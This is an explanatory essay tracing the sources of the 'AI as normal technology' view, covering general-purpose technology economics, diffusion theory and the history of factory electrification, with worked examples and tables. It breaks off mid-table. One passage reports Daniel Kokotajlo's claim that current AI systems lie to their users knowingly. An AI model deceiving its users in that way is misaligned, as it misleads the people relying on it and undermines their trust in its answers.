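# Intellectual sources of the view that AI is a normal technology

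## What is the view of AI as normal technology, and which sources do its authors name?

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform work, business and government, but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that societies can govern it by much the same means as other powerful technologies. The name comes from an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. Its authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are computer scientists at Princeton University who had already written *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that do not work as their sellers claim.

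Kapoor presents the essay as a defence of an older idea. In a later book talk hosted by the Internet Archive, he said that economists had long thought of AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. He said this common-sense idea needed a defence because popular discussion had moved so far towards picturing AI as a new kind of being. If he is right, the view largely applies older ideas to a new case, and it can be no stronger than those ideas and their fit with AI.

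### The thesis and its rival

Narayanan and Kapoor intend their title as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that current AI is a tool, and that picturing it as a humanlike intelligence does not help explain its effects on society. The prediction is that the largest economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, and that people and organisations will still be in control when AI is far more advanced. The prescription is to keep AI as a tool, which they think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A reader can accept one of these without the others, for example by agreeing that the chatbots of 2025 were tools but doubting that their successors will be.

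The authors predict what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. They also don't try to predict what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe. They write that a person at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

In slides prepared for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarized each of the essay's four parts in one line. AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. At work, everything will change yet mostly stay the same. On catastrophic risks, there is work to do, but "we're on track". Policymakers should promote the adoption of AI and improve resilience, a society's capacity to absorb and recover from harms it did not foresee.

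The word "normal" has caused some confusion. A normal technology can be as important as electricity, and its effects can be unpredictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that nobody could have worked out the social effects of cars and social media from the technology alone, and they expect the same of AI. They therefore reject technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. They concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to signal opposition to people who treat AI as an exception.

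Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "superintelligence worldview" for the view that AI may soon become a highly autonomous entity more capable than humans. Its most discussed statement in 2025 was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that happened to come out two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*. In a New York Times interview quoted by Prospect magazine, Kokotajlo said that current AI systems were lying to their users and that "we're pretty sure they knew". Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of thinking, which treats AI as something like a separate species.

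The two camps also disagree about where to intervene. Both accept that AI's capabilities may keep rising without limit. The fear is that more capable systems will gain more power, meaning the ability to change the world around them, and that people will then lose control. In the superintelligence worldview, nobody can reliably stop very capable systems from gaining power, so safety depends on alignment, the effort to make a system's aims agree with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment but a good deal of faith in preventing AI systems from gaining power.

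This reflects a dispute about recursive self-improvement, an accelerating loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. The journalist Derek Thompson, who counts the essay among the best and wisest writing on AI, says the other camp expects this loop to produce superintelligence. Alexander considered it a central point of disagreement and was surprised that the essay barely discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie mostly outside the systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote to the same reply, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This concession is more significant than its place in a footnote suggests, because it means the external obstacles might not hold.

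### The causal chain

In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the core of their thesis, that a long causal chain connects increases in AI's capabilities to effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Individuals, companies and governments therefore have many points at which they can shape the outcome, and they need to worry less about how fast capabilities grow. The authors call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who shares their outlook. They add that no one should adopt the view because a new model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough.

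The chain is hard to dispute in this bare form, but it is too weak to support a forecast that AI's effects will take decades. That forecast also requires that the links in the chain are slow and that AI will not speed them up much. The authors draw mostly on the history and theory of earlier technologies to argue that the links are slow.

The essay divides the chain into stages. Invention is developing a new method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is turning a method into a product that people or businesses can use. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require new laws, new norms and changes to how firms are structured. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, gives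 an example from law. Creating the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and getting law firms to take up the tool widely is diffusion.

In his World Bank slides, Narayanan divides diffusion into two stages, for a total of four. He gives an example and a usual measure for each stage, and lists obstacles that slow the process.

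| Stage | Example | Usual measure | One thing that slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities (invention) | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products and applications (innovation) | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps people at work | Systems can do a task but not reliably |
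| Early adoption (diffusion) | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn and to change habits |
| Adaptation (diffusion) | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

In his Internet Archive talk, Kapoor gave the example of Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic. Many people who were not software engineers had recently found that they could write programs with it. He said the underlying capability had existed for about three years and the recent change was in the product. He expected the real gains in software to come later, once companies had reorganised how they review and test code, because an engineer who writes a hundred times more code than before creates a backlog for the people who check it.

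The stages bear mainly on the economic half of the view. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set and reject the other. Thompson does roughly that, agreeing that AI will affect jobs slowly but doubting that ordinary policy can handle its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan explained why the two arguments are separate in a reply to him in May 2026. Their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but a criminal who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how much a society invests in resilience. Histories of electrification can therefore support the economic half of the view but provide very little support for the safety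 half.

### What the authors say about their sources

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge their sources most plainly in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that their framework "is adapted from the classic diffusion-of-innovations theory", a body of research on how new ideas and technologies spread. They say recent writers on geopolitical competition in AI also influenced it, but name only the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In his slides, Narayanan likewise introduces the stages under the heading "Applying diffusion-of-innovations theory to AI".

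Narayanan and Kapoor already cited Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in the original essay. They cite it under the first figure, where they write that AI has its impact when improvements in methods become applications and spread through the productive sectors of the economy, and again near the end. Kapoor gave Ding fuller credit in *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation*, a short forecast he wrote as a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation. There he took from Ding the idea of an "innovation fallacy", the mistake of expecting economic benefits from advances in a technology alone, when they come from its adoption in sectors such as healthcare, education and finance. Narayanan's slides include a close variant, "the innovation-diffusion fallacy", next to the advice that governments should promote diffusion.

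The view draws just as directly on economics, though its authors acknowledged this less formally. Kapoor told his Internet Archive audience that "we took this concept of general purpose technologies" and then looked at where applying it to AI would lead. He credited the term to economists but didn't name any.

Everett Rogers is missing from these acknowledgements, although his 1962 book popularised diffusion theory, according to the encyclopedia article *Diffusion of innovations*. One reader commented that it was hard to find the essay credible without any mention of him. The complaint is fair as applied to Part I, on the speed of change, where Narayanan and Kapoor define adoption and diffusion and discuss both at length without naming Rogers. By September they had acknowledged the theory in the guide, again without naming him. This is more a failure to give credit than an attempt to hide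 an influence, but readers have to work out for themselves which parts of a large theory Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

The essay has three kinds of links to older work, and some are firmer than others. An acknowledged source is one from which the authors say they took an idea. These include diffusion theory, Ding and the concept of a general-purpose technology. Cited evidence is work that the authors use to support a particular point without saying that it shaped their thinking. The main example is the economic historian Paul David, whose account of electrification they use to show that a lag of decades has happened before. A resemblance is a likeness with no documented debt. One example is the "J-curve", the idea that firms lose money while they retrain staff and change their systems, and gain from a new technology only afterwards. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier raised this idea while moderating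 Kapoor's talk. Kapoor agreed and added that whole institutions might have to bear such costs, which shows that the idea fits his view but not that he got the view from it.

Graded in this way, the main sources and the claims they feed are as follows.

- The economics of general-purpose technologies, an acknowledged source, feeds the claim that a powerful invention does little for the economy until people in many sectors have found out how to apply it.
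- Paul David's history of electrification is cited evidence for the claim that this can take decades, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before electric power paid off.
- Diffusion-of-innovations theory, an acknowledged source, lies behind the stages and the separation of one user's decision from the spread of a technology through society.
- Jeffrey Ding's work, also acknowledged, feeds the claim that economic advantage comes from spreading a technology widely, and with it the advice to promote diffusion.
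- The authors' own paper *Against Predictive Optimization* is cited evidence that organisations making high-stakes decisions about individuals still mostly use statistical methods that are decades old.
- Their earlier writing on AI hype, including *AI Snake Oil*, feeds the claim that benchmark scores say little about usefulness. It also supplied the "ladder of generality", their picture of computing as a series of steps that each make it easier to give a computer a new task.
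- System safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems, is an acknowledged source of their ideas about controlling AI. Legal and ecological studies of resilience, which they cite, support their policy advice.

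## What is a general-purpose technology, and why does its value depend on other people's inventions?

The idea of a general-purpose technology, which Kapoor credited to economists without naming them, goes back to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. They circulated a paper on it in 1992 and published it in 1995 as *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* Most formal theories of growth at the time treated technology as a single number that multiplied the output of workers and machines. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wanted to describe how one invention spreads through an economy, and why even a good invention can spread slowly.

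The three defining features (wide use, continuing improvement and further invention by users) come from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper. They explained the third by "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes research more productive in the sectors that use it. Electric motors, for example, cut factories' energy bills but also let engineers design better factories. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote that most such technologies work by "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". People other than the inventor usually have to take up those opportunities.

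### A producer and its users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one producer of the technology and several user sectors. For semiconductors, the producer is the chip industry, and the users include the makers of computers, hearing aids and cars. The producer chooses the quality of its technology, *z*, and its price. Each user sector chooses how much to invest in its own inventions and reaches a level of technology, *T*. For a car maker, *T* would cover the software that controls an engine and the parts that work with it.

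Improvements in a general-purpose technology and in the products that use it make each other more profitable. A faster chip makes it more profitable to write better engine software, and better engine software increases chip sales, which makes it more profitable to improve the chip. If a user sector earns *V(z, T)*, where *z* is the quality of the general-purpose technology and *T* is the level of the sector's own technology, a rise in *T* adds more to *V* when *z* is high. An improvement on either side can therefore lead to a long series of improvements on both.

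Each side pays the full cost of its own investment but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a chip maker could spend 6 on an improvement that would add 4 to its own profits and 5 to its customers'. The improvement would be worth 9 in total, but the chip maker would lose 2 by making it. It could try to collect more by raising its price, but then its customers would have less reason to design products around the chip. The customers have the same problem, since some of the gain from a new product goes to the chip maker as extra sales. Both sides therefore invest too little, and each invests even less when it sees the other doing little.

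User sectors also hold each other back, even if they have no dealings with each other, because they all rely on the same technology and its producer improves it only if enough of them will buy. Suppose a better chip costs 6 to develop, and the chip maker earns an extra 2.5 from each sector that has built products around its chips. Two such sectors would bring in only 5, so the chip maker would not develop the better chip unless a third sector raised the total to 7.5. A maker of medical scanners that puts off its own research can therefore prevent car makers from getting a better chip. It has no reason to take their loss into account, and probably doesn't know about it.

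### Why waiting can be stable

An even simpler example shows how both sides can hold back from investing in the first place. Suppose the producer and one user sector must each decide whether to invest. Investing costs 6. It returns 10 to each side if both invest, but only 4 to a side that invests alone. A side that waits pays nothing and gets nothing.

| | User invests | User waits |
|---|---|---|
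| **Producer invests** | Each gains 4 | Producer loses 2, user gets 0 |
| **Producer waits** | Producer gets 0, user loses 2 | Each gets 0 |

Neither side wants to stop investing while the other invests, because it would give up a gain of 4, and neither wants to start while the other waits, because it would lose 2. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium: neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The two sides can therefore go on waiting for years, even though both know they would gain 4 each if both invested.

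The outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. A user who thinks the producer will invest with probability *p* expects to gain 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, by investing, which is positive only if *p* is more than one third. A user who thinks the technology is a fad will wait, and if enough users wait, the lack of investment will make it look like a fad.

The two sides can get around this problem by signing a contract, though it is hard to write one about inventions that nobody has made yet. A large buyer can also promise to pay for early versions, as the US military and space programme did for semiconductors. Or one company can develop both the technology and its applications, as Anthropic does when it sells a coding tool built on its own models and so collects the return on both. An AI company can't reorganise a hospital or a court in the same way, so the problem is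 probably worse there than in software.

### Why output can stall

Trajtenberg and another economist, Elhanan Helpman, extended the idea in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). They modelled a whole economy in which each new general-purpose technology needs its own complementary inputs, such as machines and components designed to work with it. The technology has little effect until enough of these inputs exist, so growth comes in cycles with two phases. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall in the first phase, and growth starts in earnest only in the second.

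The fall comes from moving people and money out of ordinary production. Take an economy of 100 workers who each make one unit a year. If 10 of them leave to develop components for a new technology, output drops to 90 and stays there until the components are ready. If the technology then lets each of the other 90 make 1.2 units, output rises to 108. Someone who measured the economy during the first phase would conclude that the technology was doing harm.

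In a follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg let sectors adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. This model fits AI better, because programmers took up AI long before most hospitals did.

The historical evidence for such a stall is mixed. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared how the US economy reacted to electricity and to information technology, and found a stronger productivity slowdown in the computer era. But other technologies, including the laser, spread without any clear slowdown. Hospitals, shops and observatories could use lasers without reorganising, so adopting them caused little disruption.

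The early models also made some unrealistic assumptions. Most assumed that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time, that it arrives from outside the economy, and that everyone recognises it at once and can foresee its value over its whole life. Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey dropped these assumptions in a 2011 model, in which several such technologies exist side by side and nobody knows how they will turn out. In their simulations, slowdowns and surges did not regularly follow the arrival of a new technology, because the effects of technologies at different stages tended to cancel out. A slowdown may therefore follow a new general-purpose technology but doesn't have to, so productivity figures, whether weak or strong, are a poor test of whether AI is a general-purpose technology in its first phase.

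### Disputes over the concept

Economists have never agreed on which technologies count as general-purpose. Some accept only steam, electricity and perhaps computing. Lipsey, Carlaw and Clifford Bekar's much longer list runs from the domestication of plants and writing to the internet, and includes ways of organising work such as the factory system. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) worried that "the concept may be getting out of hand". They doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggested that some entries were parts of deeper breakthroughs.

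Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar responded to this kind of criticism with a stricter definition. They had started with four criteria: scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, use in many different products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. They later settled on six characteristics.

- The technology develops together with a cluster of others that support it, as electricity did with generators and transmission lines.
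- It makes possible many further inventions that would otherwise be impossible or too expensive.
- Some of those inventions change economic, social and political life.
- It has no close substitutes.
- It has a wide array of applications.
- It starts out crude and becomes more complex over time.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's definition is stricter mainly because it rules out technologies with close substitutes. It is looser than some other definitions because it admits technologies with a single basic use, such as the three-masted sailing ship, if that use matters across most of the economy. It also doesn't require a technology to raise productivity. If it did, nobody could use the concept to find out when such technologies raise productivity.

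The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that his discipline needs the concept. He points out that an invention with one purpose, such as the cotton gin, can raise productivity a great deal, while one with many purposes, such as the felt-tipped pen, can raise it very little. He also questions whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong in one category. Lipsey and his colleagues reply that the felt-tipped pen fails their test because it has plenty of substitutes. They accept that the category's boundary is fuzzy, but say the same is true of monopoly and oligopoly, which economists still find useful.

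Their answer on the pen is convincing, but Field's doubt about the histories is harder to dismiss. Economists can define a class however they like, but they can't assume that what happened to one member will happen to the next. It is also difficult to test whether a technology belongs to the class. In a 2004 study of patent citations, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that electricity patents scored lower for generality than patents in some other fields, such as chemicals. Defenders of the concept answered, reasonably, that inventors don't cite electricity when they patent a radio or a computer, because everyone takes it for granted. But almost no evidence could remove a major technology from the list if, as they also argued, failing to find the six characteristics can never prove that a technology lacks them, because later research might find them.

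It can also be hard to say when a technology becomes general-purpose. By Lipsey and his colleagues' account, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but people can argue about when it changed. This uncertainty is less of a problem for economists who study the past than for anyone who wants to use the category to forecast what a young technology will do.

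### Does AI qualify?

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), by four economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, is the most detailed attempt to answer this question for recent AI. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and similar output. The economists had little direct evidence on productivity, so they asked what class of invention generative AI belonged to. They compared three classes, represented by the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

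The light bulb represents inventions that raise productivity once. Better lighting let people see their work and reduced accidents. Output per hour grew faster than usual while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, growth returned to its old rate, but output per hour stayed higher. If such an invention adds 10 per cent to output per hour and takes ten years to spread, growth is about one percentage point a year faster during those ten years.

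The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, is an example of a general-purpose technology. It leads to further inventions, each of which raises growth temporarily, as the light bulb did. Because these effects overlap, the faster growth lasts longer. Improvements to the dynamo prolong that growth further by making new uses affordable.

The microscope is what economists call an invention of a method of invention. It makes research more efficient, which leads to more new ideas in many fields. Other examples include the printing press and the corporate research laboratory.

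Continuing improvement is the requirement that generative AI most clearly meets. Baily and colleagues distinguish better performance from bigger budgets, since productivity rises only when the same inputs achieve more. They found large productivity gains. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip could perform 0.3 trillion operations per second in 2007, while a $299 chip could perform 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 24 per cent a year.

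There was also fairly strong evidence that users were making further inventions, including coding assistants, more capable robots and new ways of organising product design. Bresnahan had noticed that earlier machine learning spread first in companies such as Amazon, which had been digital from the start and needed few other changes to use it. This fits his model with Trajtenberg, since AI spread quickly where the complementary investment already existed, while other firms had to make that investment first.

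Baily and colleagues had the most difficulty showing that AI was widely adopted. A Census Bureau survey found that about 9 per cent of US firms used AI to produce goods or services, while one by the consultancy McKinsey found that 72 per cent used it in at least one business function. McKinsey surveyed mainly large corporations, and its question also covered support work such as marketing. Both figures are now old, and the Census share has since risen, so the case for AI as a general-purpose technology is stronger than when the four economists called it "compelling".

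They did not need to assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every task. They argue that technical feasibility is not enough to raise productivity. Physicists can turn lead into gold, for example, but only at a ruinous cost. For a cautious view of AI's abilities, they refer readers to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 work. But even if generative AI does everything they expect, growth may not speed up much. If the gains from earlier computing and machine learning are fading, generative AI must replace them just to keep growth at its recent rate.

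### When the technology helps to invent its own complements

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a new method of invention, like the microscope. It can fill in missing parts of scientific images, find patterns in large bodies of text, simulate experiments and draft papers. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) likewise describes AI as probably both.

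In mid-2025 the evidence for this was only suggestive. Scientists accounted for 6.4 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Claude, about seven times their share of employment. But tasks that Baily and colleagues linked to scientific discovery made up only 0.9 per cent of all requests, so scientists were mostly using Claude for other things. In early drafts, Baily and colleagues cited a study that claimed a large speed-up in materials research, but they dropped it after the study author's own institution questioned the work. They also described an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research by itself, in which coding errors ruined five of twelve experiments. That result is now a poor guide to what AI can do in research, because newer systems have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

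If AI speeds up invention, the comparison with electricity is weaker. Engineers and managers had to work out how to design factories that made the best use of the dynamo, which is part of the reason electrification took so long. AI can do some of this complementary work itself, and so reduce what users have to invest.

In the earlier example, a user who invests alone gets a return of 4, so at a cost of 6 it prefers to wait. If AI cuts that cost to 3, the user gains 1 even if the producer does nothing, so it invests. The producer can then count on the user's investment and invests too. Waiting is no longer a stable outcome, which removes one of the main reasons for expecting a slow start.

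How much AI can cut the cost depends on what the money is for. It can write new software for a hospital, but the hospital still has to retrain its staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy regulators. If these tasks account for 5 of the 6, the hospital would still pay 5 for a return of 4 even if the software were free, so it will wait. People who disagree about how quickly AI will have effects are partly disagreeing about these tasks' share of the cost, which surely differs between sectors. I expect it to be low in software and high in medicine.

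The history of computing is partial evidence that a technology can speed up research and still take decades to raise productivity. Baily and colleagues list computers both as a general-purpose technology and, in the form of IBM's 1964 mainframe and the later personal computer, as an invention of a method of invention. Yet by their account, the surge in productivity from information technology came some fifty years after the basic advances of the late 1940s. The IMF gives another reason for delay, using the example of steam power, which at first reached only a small part of the economy, so rapid progress there could not do much for the economy as a whole.

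The precedent is limited because the mainframe did calculations for researchers who had already decided what to calculate, whereas AI systems can now also propose the ideas and write the programs. AI can also help improve AI, which in the model would increase innovation by the technology's producers as well as its users. Some growth models that include automated research therefore predict far larger effects, though their assumptions are disputed.

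### What the 2025 essay took from the concept

Narayanan and Kapoor took from this literature the claim that AI affects the economy through its applications, and that better methods alone do little. In the model, a laboratory that releases a more capable system raises *z*, but the gain stays small where users have not raised *T*. The claim requires only that steam, electricity and computing each needed a great deal of further invention by other people, whether or not they form a single class, so Field's criticism does little to weaken it.

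The model also gives a good reason for the essay's advice to promote adoption. If users invest too little because some of the benefit goes to others, training, subsidies or government purchases can leave everyone better off. But then slow progress is partly a failure of coordination, which better policy or a few large companies might overcome, so the delay is not a fixed property of such technologies.

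The model explains why there may be a delay between a powerful invention and its effects, but it also doesn't specify how long the delay will last, which could be three years or forty. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on history, above all the electrification of factories. David and Wright, who studied that case closely, thought it helped explain why computers had been slow to raise productivity. But they warned against using it to predict the pace of what came next, because that would depend on business decisions and public policies that nobody had made yet.

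## Why did electricity take decades to raise productivity?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had been buying computers for years, but productivity was growing more slowly than before. Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when an economy gets more out of the same inputs. US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1890 and 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

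Economists offered three kinds of explanation for this "productivity paradox". Some said that official statistics missed much of what computers produced, and others that enthusiasts had exaggerated what computers could do. David thought that computers would raise productivity, but only after a long and expensive transition. He argued in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) and again in a 1990 paper that an observer in 1900 could have said of dynamos what Solow said of computers. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing did not see large gains from it until the 1920s.

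### From one engine to many motors

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports from the time to describe this system and its problems. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting to oil and align, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. The belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, which helped fires spread.

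Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Early on, they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The change made sense for a mill some distance from its river, because wires could bring in power from a dam, and for small workshops, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Steam was still cheaper for most large factories.

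In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total. With group drive, a manager could stop one department while the others kept working, and an architect could put workshops in separate wings. It also typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even at the top of both ranges, the fuel saving was less than 1 per cent of those costs.

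The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive. A shared motor only had to handle the average load of its group, while a separate motor had to handle the heaviest load of its machine, so unit drive could need five to seven times as much motor capacity. Its main benefit was removing the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through the factory. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been in the way, the light was better, and a broken motor stopped only one machine.

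Some manufacturers understood early that electric motors could raise output. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably exaggerate what an ordinary factory could expect. But they show that people knew about the main benefit of electric power some twenty years before it appeared in national figures.

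Devine gives several reasons why unit drive did not become the most common system until after the First World War. Engineers disagreed about whether it was worth the extra cost, and one at General Electric was recommending group drive for many uses as late as 1926. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and had to redesign them for motors. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive went mostly into new plants. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

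Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. Connecting to the grid did not by itself make a factory more productive, so some utilities helped customers use electricity. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation work for free.

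### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for US manufacturing show that productivity at first rose little as electric motors spread. Both productivity indexes below are set at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electricity's share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Over 53% | 187 | 49 |
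| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a minor source of power to the main one, but output per hour rose by only 28 per cent and output per unit of capital fell by 30 per cent. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 per cent and output per unit of capital by more than half. Electricity's share of power can't explain this difference, because it rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year in both periods. The change in how factories used electricity fits the timing much better. David found a strong association between the surge and the use of small motors to drive individual machines.

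David and Wright found the same break in total factor productivity. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They used the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which raises all industries together, and "mushroom" growth, which springs up in a few unconnected places. Growth in the 1920s looked like the yeast kind, so David and Wright searched for causes that affected nearly all of manufacturing.

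Economic historians have attributed the rapid growth of American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to both electrification and the rising price of labour. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States, but the war and then the immigration laws of the 1920s ended this. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became more careful about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Conditions for investment were also good, so companies were building new plants and could design them around electric motors. Growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity to electrification, leaving at least half to other causes.

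The timing also differed between countries. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) compares the United States with Britain, Japan and Germany. In Britain, manufacturing output per worker grew by 1.3 per cent a year before the First World War and sped up clearly only in the 1930s, to 2.5 per cent. In Japan it grew by 0.9 per cent a year up to 1927 and by 3.1 per cent over the following eleven years. Electricity had spread more slowly in both countries than in the United States. Germany had no such acceleration, as its growth of 2.8 per cent a year between 1925 and 1938 was about the same as in its best periods before the war and did not make up for what it had lost in between. The delay between electrification and faster productivity growth therefore varied, even among industrial countries that could all buy similar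 motors.

### Waiting for power or learning to use it

More recent research challenges the idea that factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared American industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. The productivity gap between them grew faster in counties near an early hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheaper, and the difference was already visible in 1900. By 1920, being near hydropower had raised productivity in an industry that needed a lot of power by about 10 per cent relative to one that needed little.

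Industries with cheap electricity also reorganised quickly. Within ten years they used more capital per worker, employed fewer craftsmen and had a wider variety of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries nationwide, they found the familiar long delay. Their explanation is that early electricity was not yet worth its cost for most factories.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, reached a similar conclusion from records of individual North Carolina factories. The share of the state's textile mills that used electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Mills that electrified became more productive and produced more than mills that did not. Damron followed the same mills over time, which reduces the risk of mistaking the effects of good management for those of electric power.

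Damron also found that factories with water power were less likely to switch to electricity than those with steam, probably because they had already spent money on dams and wheels that they could not recover. Partnerships and individual owners were less likely to switch than corporations, which could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres.

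Both studies suggest that many factories spent much of the delay waiting for affordable power or for the money to rebuild. But they don't show that reorganising was easy. Fiszbein and colleagues measured differences between industries and between places, and their method removes any gain that reached all of manufacturing at once, as most of the 1920s surge did. Cheap power may have brought quick local benefits, and the full benefits of a new kind of factory may have come only later, when many industries had worked out how to build one.

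### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) is a modern version of David's argument. It combines his third explanation of the paradox with the first, that statistics miss part of what an economy produces. A new technology needs complementary investment, such as training staff and redesigning procedures. National statistics mostly don't count this work as output in the way they count a new machine, although it also creates something of lasting value.

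The usual method for measuring productivity growth begins with the growth of output. It subtracts the growth of capital and the growth of labour, each weighted by its share of income:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

If some workers spend a year redesigning procedures, their hours count as labour, but the new procedures don't count as output, so productivity looks lower than it is. In later years the procedures help to produce goods but don't count as capital, so productivity looks higher than it is. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

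In an example that ignores other inputs, a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It moves five of them to reorganisation for a year, then moves them back to production.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Workers reorganising | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 106 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
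| Output including the new asset | 100 | 100 | 106 |

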